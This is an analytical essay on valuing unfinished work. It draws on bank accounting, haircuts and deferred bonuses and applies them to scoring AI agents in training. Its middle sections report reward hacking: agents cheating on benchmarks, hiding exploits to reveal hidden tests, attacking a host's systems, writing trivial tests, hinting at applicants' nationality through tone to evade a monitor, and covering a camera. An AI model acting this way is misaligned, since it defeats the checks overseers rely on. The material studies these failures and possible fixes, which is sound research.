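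The bank had classified most of its bonds as held to maturity, which let it keep them on its books at cost. According to its annual report, these bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value at the end of 2022, when the bank's total equity was about $16 billion. The rules for a bank of its size also let it ignore unrealized losses on its other bonds when calculating its regulatory capital.

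The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. Managers therefore had little reason to worry about unrealized losses. As rates rose, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it, because managers were focused on short-term profit. When the interest-rate risk from its bonds and deposits exceeded an internal limit, the bank changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk.

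On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

Regulators could see the losses. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that the bank reported the market value of its held-to-maturity bonds to them every quarter, and called it "shocking" that examiners had missed how rising rates were hurting the bank. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, also blamed the bank for ignoring early signs of market risk. The bonds were mostly government-backed and actively traded, so the usual objection that fair-value estimates are unreliable hardly applied. Their market prices made little difference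 because neither the managers' pay nor the bank's required capital depended on them.

It is less clear that marking the bonds would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve blamed the failure on poor management, slow supervision and looser regulation, and a lower capital figure might have started the run sooner. But it would probably have put pressure on the bank to raise money in 2022, when depositors were calmer. By May 2023, according to the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2023), the Fed planned to count more unrealized gains and losses in the capital of banks with over $100 billion of assets. The change would have captured only some of Silicon Valley Bank's losses, because it applied to a part of equity that generally excludes held-to-maturity bonds.

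### Paying for luck or for proof

In Plantin and Tirole's model, an agent earns a bonus if a market signal exceeds a threshold, or if a costly sale proves that its project is good. The table compares the costs of different thresholds under one set of assumptions. A diligent agent picks a good project 60% of the time, and selling a good project wastes half a bonus. To keep the agent diligent, a bonus has to be 80 percentage points more likely with a good project than with a bad one. The market signal follows a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations higher for good projects than for bad ones. The table measures costs in bonuses and counts only what investors pay beyond what they would pay if they could see the final payoff in time.

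| Bar | Bad projects that clear it | Good projects that miss it | Pay for luck | Cost of proof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 16% | 0.159 | 0.035 | 0.194 |
| Medium | 2% | 50% | 0.023 | 0.097 | 0.120 |
| High | 0.1% | 84% | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.194 |
| Signal ignored | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Counting only realized gains, as in the last row, costs twice as much as the medium bar. Using the market signal alone would not work, because no bar separates good projects from bad ones by more than 68 percentage points. The best contract here uses the signal when it is very favorable and pays for proof in some other cases.

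Under this contract, agents sell only winners, since selling a loser would not earn them a bonus. Plantin and Tirole therefore treat gains trading as part of a good contract, whereas Ellul and colleagues treat it as a distortion. They may disagree because they consider different numbers of assets. Each firm in Plantin and Tirole's model has one project, so investors learn everything they need to know from a sale. An insurer with thousands of bonds can sell the winners without revealing anything about the others.

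Although some use of market values is efficient, Plantin and Tirole conclude that firms rely on them too much. When a firm sells an asset, it helps other firms. More sales encourage buyers to learn what such assets are worth, so they bid more, and each sale price helps other firms judge their own assets. Because sellers bear the full cost of a sale but ignore these benefits, they sell too rarely and judge their agents by other firms' prices, which become less informative as sales become rarer. A rule that made every firm recognize unrealized gains a little more cautiously would reduce costs for all of them. Managers might still oppose it, because they benefit from being paid for luck.

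This conclusion depends on firms acting separately. Plantin and Tirole note that a fund with several related companies would consider some of the benefits that one company creates for the others. A developer that runs all of its AI agents would consider nearly all of these benefits, so it has more reason than a single firm to run a full test of one project and use the result to judge similar ones.

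Marks can also discourage agents from acting on what they know. *Marking to Market and Inefficient Investment Decisions* (Otto and Volpin, 2018) models a manager who wants a reputation for good judgement. In a simplified version of the argument, half of all managers are skilled and always right, while the rest guess. If the market is right 60% of the time, a manager who disagrees with it has a 44% chance of being skilled. If the market is right 90% of the time, the chance is only 17%. The more accurate the market is, the more a manager's reputation suffers from openly disagreeing with it, even when the manager is right. Shareholders are therefore sometimes better off not seeing the market value, even though it is informative.

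### Late rewards in training

For an AI agent, a reward that comes only at the end also slows learning. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and a single mistake ruins the project, it will complete 12% of 20-step projects but only about one in 38,000 100-step projects. Nearly every attempt at the longer project scores zero, whether the mistake came at step 3 or step 99. The odds are better on real tasks, because agents can notice and fix mistakes.

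Rogero collects many recent cases of frontier agents gaming final scores, which makes the delay harder to justify. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In June the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

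How often this happens varies greatly with the task, and results conflict on whether more capable models do it more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while the SpecBench study of long coding tasks found that less capable models do it more. But these agents interfered with the final result, or with how the developer measured it, rather than persuading anyone that their work would turn out well later.

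Some of the cheating took several steps. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. An early submission of this kind helps only by raising a later score. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such preparation because it credits early actions with the rewards that follow.

### How MONA works

An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that leads to the largest discounted sum of present and future rewards. MONA, a Google DeepMind method that rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast, removes the credit an action gets for future rewards.

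Farquhar and colleagues replace that sum with:

r₀ + A₀

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, and A₀ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent receives a score at every later step too, but each score trains only the action taken at that step. An agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful.

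Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An evaluator checks that each test is correct, but not whether the tests together cover the whole task. Thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for correctness. The program's score is the share of tests it passes, and it passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, which gives 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favors trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.1 when it rewards test writing, so it neither favors nor penalizes trivial tests.

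Farquhar and colleagues used this task in the first of their three experiments, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now well out of date. They told the model to act like a bad programmer so that training could improve it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same correct answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

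In the second experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary model rarely triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality.

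It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary was favorable and cited her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary was unfavorable and cited her lack of disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without nationality information, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its performance.

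The experiment is stronger evidence that a final score can teach hidden communication than that monitoring causes it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention it.

The third experiment used a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a block go in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added errors to the forecasts, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning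 distance long enough for the task but too short for cheating.

### What foresight gives up

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognize. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who rewarded each move based on foresight would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Otto and Volpin's manager has a similar problem, because he is rewarded more for agreeing with the evaluator than for being right about something the evaluator has missed.

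The cost depends on the quality of the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's forecasts match what the best policy would achieve. If the forecasts match what an expert would achieve from each point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose an action better than the expert's. Both results assume perfect training and accurate forecasts, but they show that an agent trained with MONA can outperform the people it learns from.

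MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, though this may be hard if the agent is much more capable than the overseer. In early 2025, before the incidents that Rogero describes, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring.

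### A hindsight score that went wrong

When Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's forecast on evidence, by trying out the action and seeing what happened, the model being trained on the loan task again learned to convey nationality through tone. They had passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that did not learn, and scored the summary by the accuracy of the copy's decision. The frozen copy followed the hint without having been trained to.

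A better forecaster would not necessarily help, because a more accurate forecast of a flawed score has the same flaws. The overseer could use a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome, to estimate how well each summary would do. Traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the hint without knowing it was there.

The researchers reply to the shopping chatbot experiments, in which hindsight ratings led to more honest advice than foresight ratings did. They classify the chatbot's false claim about the television as cheating in a single step, which they would prevent by giving the overseer better tools for checking claims. They argue that hindsight invites cheating over many steps, which is harder to detect.

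Farquhar and colleagues assume that an overseer can judge one small step well, or can get enough help to do so, but may not be able to tell that a long plan has corrupted the final result. Researchers who favor hindsight assume that an overseer is easy to mislead before the outcome but will recognize a bad outcome when it appears. Both assumptions are reasonable for the tasks the researchers tested them on.

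### Forecasts and results that agents can influence

Despite the dispute, the two sets of experiments are similar. In both, the agent wrote a message, someone else acted on it, and the outcome became the agent's score. Scoring in hindsight worked in the television case because a buyer who needs 8K is worse off without it, and the chatbot could not change the television's resolution. It failed in the loan case because the final score rewarded decisions based on nationality, and the agent could bring about such decisions by changing its tone.

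Whether foresight (scoring the forecast) or hindsight (scoring the result) is safer depends on which of the two the agent can raise more. In the shopping example, lying about the television was worth −0.4 on average and honesty was worth 0.91, a difference of 1.31. The lie raised the customer's forecast by 1.4, from −0.4 to 1, so it scored slightly better than honesty under foresight. Under hindsight, the lie gained nothing. Foresight is the safer score where an agent can raise the result by more than it can raise the forecast.

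| Task | What raises the forecast | What raises the observed result | Safer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a television | A false claim about its features | Only a suitable television | Result |
| Writing tests, then a program | Correct tests, whether trivial or thorough | Trivial tests | Forecast |
| Summarizing loan applications | Leaving out nationality | Hinting at nationality | Forecast |
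| Playing Go | Moves that experts understand | Only winning | Result |

This rule works for simple cases but not for the long projects where early scoring is most tempting. A longer project gives an agent more chances to interfere with how people measure the result. But the agent also learns more about the project than its overseer knows, so it can more easily sway the overseer's forecasts. Enron did both with the Blockbuster contract. It supplied the optimistic assumptions behind the appraisal, then arranged a sale that made the estimated profit look realized.

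Neither group of researchers tested a task in which the agent could both influence the forecast and tamper with the result. The chatbot could lie about a television but could not tamper with it, and the loan model could not raise its forecast by arguing for its summary. For a fair comparison, researchers would give a current frontier agent a project lasting weeks, let it report on its own progress, and give it access to the system that measures the result. They could then train one copy on forecasts and another on results, and judge both by a measure that neither copy could manipulate.

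## Haircuts for illiquidity, size and uncertainty

A developer can credit an agent with the mark minus a deduction, or haircut, instead of crediting the whole mark or nothing until settlement. Banks and regulators make such deductions because the holder may need time to sell, may own too much to sell at the quoted price, or may have valued the asset with a bad model.

### Time needed to sell

The term "haircut" comes from secured lending. In a repo, or repurchase agreement, a borrower hands over a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards. With a 10% haircut, the borrower gets $90 for a $100 bond. The $10 difference protects the lender if the borrower defaults and the bond's price falls before the lender can sell it.

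Gorton and Metrick (2009), in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, found that the average haircut on bonds backed by pools of loans rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. A bank that had financed $100 billion of these bonds entirely through repo would have had to find nearly $50 billion elsewhere or sell bonds. According to NBER's *The Repo Market and the Start of the Financial Crisis*, haircuts rose even on highly rated collateral. ICMA, a trade body for the bond and repo markets, argues that Gorton and Metrick calibrated their model badly. Haircuts also don't show how much lending stopped, so they are better evidence that lenders' terms can change abruptly than of the size of the run.

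The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, link the haircut to the time a lender would need to sell. If the haircut for ten business days is known, the haircut for T days is:

haircut(T) = haircut(10) × √(T/10)

Daily price changes are roughly independent, so their variances add up and the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. A haircut of 8% for ten days therefore becomes about 11% for 20 days and 40% for a year of 250 trading days.

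For ten years the formula gives a haircut of 126%, which is impossible for an asset that can't be worth less than zero. The formula adds percentages that should compound. If we compound them, the haircut is 1 − 0.92^√(T/10), which is still 11% for 20 days but 73% for ten years.

For an AI agent's project, the closest equivalent of the time needed to sell an asset is how long the developer must wait before stopping or redirecting the project. By this reasoning, a project the developer reviews every two weeks needs a much smaller haircut than one that runs unattended for a year.

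### Size of the holding

A quoted price applies to a small trade, and a large sale pushes the price down. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, suggest valuing a holding at what its owner would receive for all of it. They draw on studies of large trades, which find that by the end of a sale the price has typically fallen by:

final drop = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the holding, V is the amount that normally trades in a day, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant near 1. The first shares sell for almost the full price. Because the average of √x between 0 and 1 is two-thirds, the average share loses two-thirds of the final drop:

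haircut = ⅔ × Yσ√(Q/V)

Suppose a fund holds $500 million of a company's shares, $50 million of the shares trade each day, and the price typically moves by 2% a day. If Y is 1, the last share sells for 6.3% less than the first, and the average loss is 4.2%, or $21 million. Caccioli and colleagues give a similar example with a drop of about 6%. They state that Y is 0.5, but that drop requires a Y of 1. A holding four times as large would need twice the percentage haircut, so it would lose eight times as many dollars.

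The formula assumes that the seller accounts for no more than about 20% of daily trading, so the sale in this example would take at least 50 trading days. A faster sale would probably cost more.

Buying pushes the price up, so a fund can create its own unrealized gain. If the fund builds up the same holding gradually, it pays on average 4.2% above the starting price but values every share at the latest price, which is 6.3% above it. The fund reports a gain of about 2% that would disappear if it tried to sell. If the fund borrowed to buy and its own money covers less than 4.2% of the holding, it looks solvent at the quoted price but couldn't repay its lenders by selling.

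ASC 820 and IFRS 13 don't allow accountants to make a deduction for the size of a holding when the asset has a quoted price in an active market. The holding's fair value is that price times the quantity, even if a normal day's trading could not absorb the whole holding. The argument is that size is a feature of the holder, not the asset, so two funds with the same shares should report the same price per share. This makes accounts easier to compare, but it isn't a good reason to pay a manager as if the fund could sell everything at that price. A firm can still make the deduction when it calculates pay.

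Nobody has shown that the square-root formula applies outside markets. But a developer could easily make the same mistake with AI agents, for example by estimating that one software tool is worth $1,000 and crediting an agent with $500,000 for making 500 similar ones.

### Uncertainty about the mark

EU banks must make a deduction for uncertainty in their marks when they calculate their regulatory capital. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/101* (2016) requires them to reduce fair value to a "prudent value", meaning a price at which they are 90% confident they could sell or do better. This lowers the bank's capital but not its reported profit. If the possible values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then:

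prudent value = mark − 1.28s

Suppose valuations of the earlier ten-year contract from reasonable models average $6.5 million, with a standard deviation of $1 million. Its prudent value is then $5.2 million.

To allow for errors in a model, a bank compares values from alternative models and finds the 90% point in their range. If it can't do this, it may use expert judgement, but it has to tell its regulator and check the method every year against models for which it can calculate a range. It also makes separate deductions for trading costs and for holdings that would take more than ten days to sell. Capital rules therefore require an adjustment for size, which accounting rules forbid. To avoid double counting, the bank reduces these deductions by any amount it has already taken off fair value for the same reason.

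If a bank can't assess a position in these ways, the regulation's much harsher fallback requires it to deduct the whole unrealized profit and, for assets other than derivatives, another 25% of what remains. If the bank paid 80 for an asset and marks it at 100, it deducts 20 and then 25% of 80, which leaves 60. If it marks the asset at 200, it deducts 120 and then 20, which also leaves 60, so it gains nothing by raising the mark.

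The regulation also takes into account that errors partly cancel out across positions. Under the simpler of its two methods, a bank counts only half of each deduction for price uncertainty, trading costs and model risk. For a large number of equal positions, half is about right if their errors have a correlation of 0.25. If the errors were independent, a bank with 100 such positions would need only a tenth of the summed deductions, but if the errors were identical, it would need the full amount.

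In 2020 the EU temporarily reduced the share that counted from 50% to 34%. The European Banking Authority (EBA 2020) explained that the pandemic had caused extreme volatility and made prices vary unusually widely. The change may have prevented some forced sales, but it also made the haircuts less cautious just when marks were least certain. Caccioli and colleagues suggest another way to avoid sudden jumps, by estimating volatility and trading volume over about six months and leaving out the most recent week.

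The 50% share applied again from 2021. EBA (2024) proposed further amendments in January 2024, partly because deductions varied too much between banks. Even a standard as precise as 90% confidence evidently leaves much room for judgement.

### Cautious rewards for AI systems

An AI developer can likewise score an answer at a value that the true reward will probably exceed. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and answer B a score of 8 with a standard deviation of 1. At 90% confidence, A's score drops to 4.9 and B's to 6.7, so the developer should choose B. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies this rule to best-of-n sampling. It proves a bound on how far the chosen answer falls short of the best one, which holds with high probability. The bound shrinks in proportion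 to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it.

An ordinary reward model gives a score but no measure of how uncertain that score is. Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models separately, called an ensemble, and treating disagreement among their scores as a warning. They might then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

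Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all three:

cautious reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is a reward model's score. The formula assumes an opponent who can make low scores more probable but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence of the altered distribution from the ensemble's actual one. If β is very large, the opponent changes almost nothing and the result is close to the average score. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

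Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 10, and the other two score it at 2. The average is 8.4.

| β | Cautious reward | Average minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | −3.0 |

In the last row, the scores don't follow a bell curve, and the variance penalty takes the reward well below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as a default because small ensembles give too little information for anything more elaborate. With five models, even the variance estimate typically has an error of about 71%. They point out that disagreement between models is useful only if it reflects how wrong the models are likely to be. Their paper derives these results but doesn't test them in training.

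*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest-score approach in a variant of DPO. The variant trains several language models, infers a reward from each and takes the lowest.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value instead of subtracting from it:

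adjusted value = μ / [1 + λ(aσ_m + bσ_h)]

Here μ is the average of several value estimates, σ_m is the disagreement among them, and σ_h is the disagreement among the people who judged the reward. The constants a, b and λ set the size of the haircut. If λ, a and b are all 1 and the two disagreements add up to 1, a value of 100 falls to 50. A positive value always stays positive.

Singha tested this with simulated human judgements in a simple grid world, which had a goal worth 10 points and traps that gave misleading rewards. On the largest grid, the agent made 274 visits to traps in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard method, a reduction of 94%. Its average reward was 1.2, compared with 166 for the standard method. Singha says the low reward is intentional because the agent avoids the traps. But an average of 1.2 makes it doubtful that the agent regularly reached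 the goal, and an agent that did nothing useful would also avoid most of the traps.

### Errors that all evaluators share

Disagreement between evaluators can't reveal an error they all make. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that using an ensemble of reward models reduced gaming but did not eliminate it, because all the models in the ensemble erred in similar ways. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, than when they differed only in the final stage.

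Using evaluators from different companies may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average verdict of four evaluators: itself and three models from other developers. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the evaluators' average verdict kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent evaluators a group is worth. If J evaluators have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, then:

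effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Ten evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.

Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a shared part, with standard deviation 3, and an individual part, with standard deviation 1. Averaging ten evaluators shrinks the individual part but not the shared part, so the error of the average still has a standard deviation of about 3.0. A developer who estimates it from the evaluators' disagreement alone misses the shared part and gets about 0.3. At 90% confidence, the developer would deduct 0.4 instead of 3.9.

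More analysis of the same scores can't reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every evaluator overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores are identical to those for an answer that really is 3 points better. The developer needs outside evidence, such as a computer check of the answer or a realized outcome. If that evidence is noisy, its errors will look like a shared evaluator error. Two outside measures with independent errors can separate the evidence's errors from the evaluators' shared error.

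Cautious rewards might make shared errors more common. If disagreement reduces the reward, training favours answers that the evaluators agree on, even when the evaluators are wrong. Any group of models that relied on the AAA rating and the same five good years would probably have applied only a small haircut to UBS's super senior tranches.

### Sizing a haircut from past settlements

Realized outcomes are the most direct outside evidence. The EU regulation already uses them to set one deduction, for the cost of clients ending their contracts early. Banks must consider how often this has happened and how much they lost each time. If 5% of contracts ended early at an average loss of 40, the deduction would be 2 per contract.

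For an agent with a record of finished projects, the simplest haircut is the average overstatement:

haircut = 1 − (total realized value / total marked value)

If past marks total 1,900 and the projects delivered 1,520, the haircut is 20%. This haircut makes marks right on average but doesn't provide 90% confidence.

The developer can set the haircut by dividing each finished project's realized value by its mark and ranking the results. Suppose the agent has finished 19 projects, and the second-lowest ratio is 0.45. If the next project is similar to the earlier ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Two of those places are below 0.45, so a 55% haircut gives 90% confidence. That level of confidence requires at least nine finished projects, but the ratios don't have to follow a bell curve.

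The record has to include projects that the agent abandoned, at whatever they turned out to be worth. Otherwise an agent can get a smaller haircut by finishing only the projects that are going well. The developer also has to select projects in much the same way as before. Past results already reflect the optimizer's curse, but a haircut based on choosing the best of ten projects will be too small if the developer starts choosing the best of 1,000.

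### Research ideas before and after execution

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang provide unusually good data for sizing a haircut on research ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now well out of date, had written 24. All the ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models.

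The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. A group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had already scored the written ideas in an earlier study. The table shows average scores from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
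|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI ideas scored significantly higher than human ideas beforehand, but their scores dropped significantly more on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower than the human ideas, though this difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

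The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Later reviewers could see whether it had, and noticed when comparisons were missing or the method needed a lot of computing. Six of the AI ideas included expensive studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six made little difference to the results.

These figures suggest very different haircuts for the two sources. The overall score fell by 0.63 points (14%) for human ideas and by 1.98 points (37%) for AI ideas. Deducting the average drop for all 43 ideas, 1.38 points, from every score would have left AI ideas at 4.0 and human ideas at 3.2, even though human ideas actually ended up with the higher score. A haircut therefore needs to reflect each source's own record.

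Even separate haircuts would not show which ideas to fund. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate positive correlation, and disagreement between reviewers would make any real correlation look weaker. But if the true correlation is close to zero, the best forecast of any AI idea's score after execution is the average for all AI ideas, about 3.4, whatever its first score.

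The later scores are also estimates. They are reviewers' opinions of a short paper, and some of the ideas may prove more or less useful than they seemed after three months. But unlike the first scores, these were informed by experimental results.

### Agents that inflate their marks

Like the Bayesian correction, a flat 20% haircut fails if the agent reports 125 to get credit for 100. Training still rewards inflated marks even if the agent doesn't know about the haircut, because multiplying every score by 0.8 doesn't change which answers score highest. A flat haircut changes the agent's priorities only if the agent also earns rewards without a haircut, such as rewards for realized outcomes.

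A haircut based on the agent's own record is harder to beat. Suppose an agent's projects deliver 80 for every 100 it reports, so the firm deducts 20%. If the agent starts to report 125 for the same projects, they will deliver only 64% of their reported value. Once the record consists of such projects, the firm will deduct 36% and the agent will again receive credit for 80. But if projects take four years, the agent can receive credit for 100 instead of 80 for at least four years before the haircut begins to adjust. The firm therefore also needs to correct past rewards once outcomes are known, or withhold part of them until then.

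The EU's fallback prevents inflation immediately because the prudent value doesn't depend on the mark. But the bank also gets no credit for real gains, so the fallback makes most sense for marks that nobody can check.

An agent can also try to game a haircut for uncertainty by looking more certain, for example with the confident closing language that swayed Advani's AI judges. The measure of uncertainty should therefore come from tests or evaluators that the agent can't influence. For banks, the EU regulation requires an independent control unit to approve the deductions.

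### Novel and long projects

Large haircuts, on the other hand, may make agents too cautious. Suppose a routine project has an expected value of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and a novel one has an expected value of 70 with a standard deviation of 25. If an agent's reward is the value a project has a 90% chance of exceeding, it gets 44 for the routine project and 38 for the novel one. It will choose the routine project, although the novel one is worth 20 more on average.

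This may be sensible for a firm that can afford only one project, but it is usually a mistake for a developer with many. If the developer runs 100 novel projects with independent errors, the standard deviation of their average value is only 2.5. At 90% confidence, they are worth at least 67 each on average, compared with 49 for routine projects. The developer should therefore deduct the expected overstatement from each agent's reward, and apply most of the deduction for uncertainty to the projects as a group. But if all the projects depend on the same doubtful assumption, their errors won't average out, and the developer should keep the larger deduction.

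Haircuts on long projects can also count the same risk twice. A high discount rate, like Andersen's for the Blockbuster contract, already allows for some chance of failure, so a further haircut for the same risk would penalize an honest ten-year project twice. The EU's rule against deducting twice for the same uncertainty would prevent this.

A haircut also discourages agents less if it is temporary. If the reward is later settled in full with interest, an agent whose project succeeds gets back the amount withheld, so it loses nothing by choosing a long project as long as its account stays open.

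Finally, the developer can use one estimate to choose experiments and another to reward agents. Hahami and colleagues show that reversing two signs in their formula turns the penalty for uncertainty into a bonus. With β at 2, the answer that divided the ten reward models would score 9.6 instead of 5.1. Training an agent on that score would be risky, but it could be a good way to choose which ideas to test in a small trial, since a trial is most informative when evaluators disagree. The developer could then reward the agent based on the trial's results.

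## Deferred reward and clawback

Even after a haircut, the agent keeps too much if the project does worse than the reduced estimate, so the firm also has to adjust the reward once it knows the outcome. With a holdback, the firm withholds part of the reward until then. If the outcome is bad, the agent forfeits some or all of the withheld part. Banks call this forfeiture malus. With a clawback, the firm takes back a reward the agent has already received.

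Forfeiture is simpler than clawback because the firm only has to refuse to pay. To claw money back, it may have to sue someone who has left the firm or spent the money. The Hedge Fund Law Report, a trade publication, describes Morgan Stanley's lawsuit against Joseph Skowron, a former portfolio manager who had pleaded guilty to insider trading in 2011. It also warns that clawbacks carry legal risks for the firm.

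### Profit shares in investment funds

Some private-equity funds pay the manager a share of the profit after each sale. Others pay nothing until investors get back all the money they put in. Suppose a fund buys two companies for 100 each and gives its manager 20% of the profit. It sells one for 200 in year 3 and the other for 20 in year 8, so its total profit is 20 and the manager should get 4.

If the fund pays deal by deal, the manager receives 20 in year 3 and owes 16 back in year 8. If the fund repays its investors first, they receive the whole 200 from the first sale, and the manager gets 4 in year 8 with nothing to return. But a good manager also has to wait. If the second company had sold for 200 as well, the manager would have earned 40, all of it in year 8.

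Hedge funds usually keep each year's performance fee even if the fund later loses money. If a fund gains 100 and then loses 60, a 20% fee on the gain is 20, which is half of the remaining profit of 40. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi found that performance fees took about 50% of total profits across the industry over 22 years. Investors kept 36 cents of each dollar that their money earned above a risk-free return. The researchers attribute this to the one-sided fees, investors chasing high returns, and funds closing after losses.

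### Bank bonuses after 2008

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, issued the *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* in 2009. The standards asked large banks to defer about 40% to 60% of the variable pay of staff who could materially affect the bank's risk, and more for the most senior, for at least three years. Staff would lose unpaid amounts if the bank or their business line did badly. The standards also told banks to make staff promise not to hedge against that loss, because a banker who has insured a bonus has little reason to fear losing it.

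The EU wrote similar percentages into law. According to the consultancy Mercer, the EU later raised the minimum wait for banks from three-to-five years to four-to-five, exempting smaller banks and small bonuses. Britain went further, then partly reversed course in October 2025. Its most senior bankers had waited up to eight years for their full bonus, including up to a year in which they could not sell deferred shares. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) announced a cut to four years, with payments allowed to start after one year instead of three.

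The new rules also reduce the amount that banks must defer. Under the old rules, a bank had to defer £600,000 of a £1 million bonus. It now has to defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000. If it pays that in four equal yearly instalments, only £117,000 remains unpaid after the third.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement that sets out the new rules, reports that banks discovered 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years, but less than half within three. The regulator expects banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation. Banks can also cut a banker's unpaid bonuses from other years and claw back bonuses they have already paid. These safeguards matter more under the new rules, because a bank could have paid out 88% of a £1 million bonus before it discovers most of the problems.

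### Evidence on risk-taking

It is unclear how much deferral has changed bankers' behavior. In *CP16/24* (2024), the UK regulators say their reviews found the pay rules largely working as intended, but a bank can follow the rules without taking less risk. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) describe the evidence on pay and behavior as still limited. Some studies associate the introduction of certain pay rules with lower bank risk, but regulators made many other changes after the crisis.

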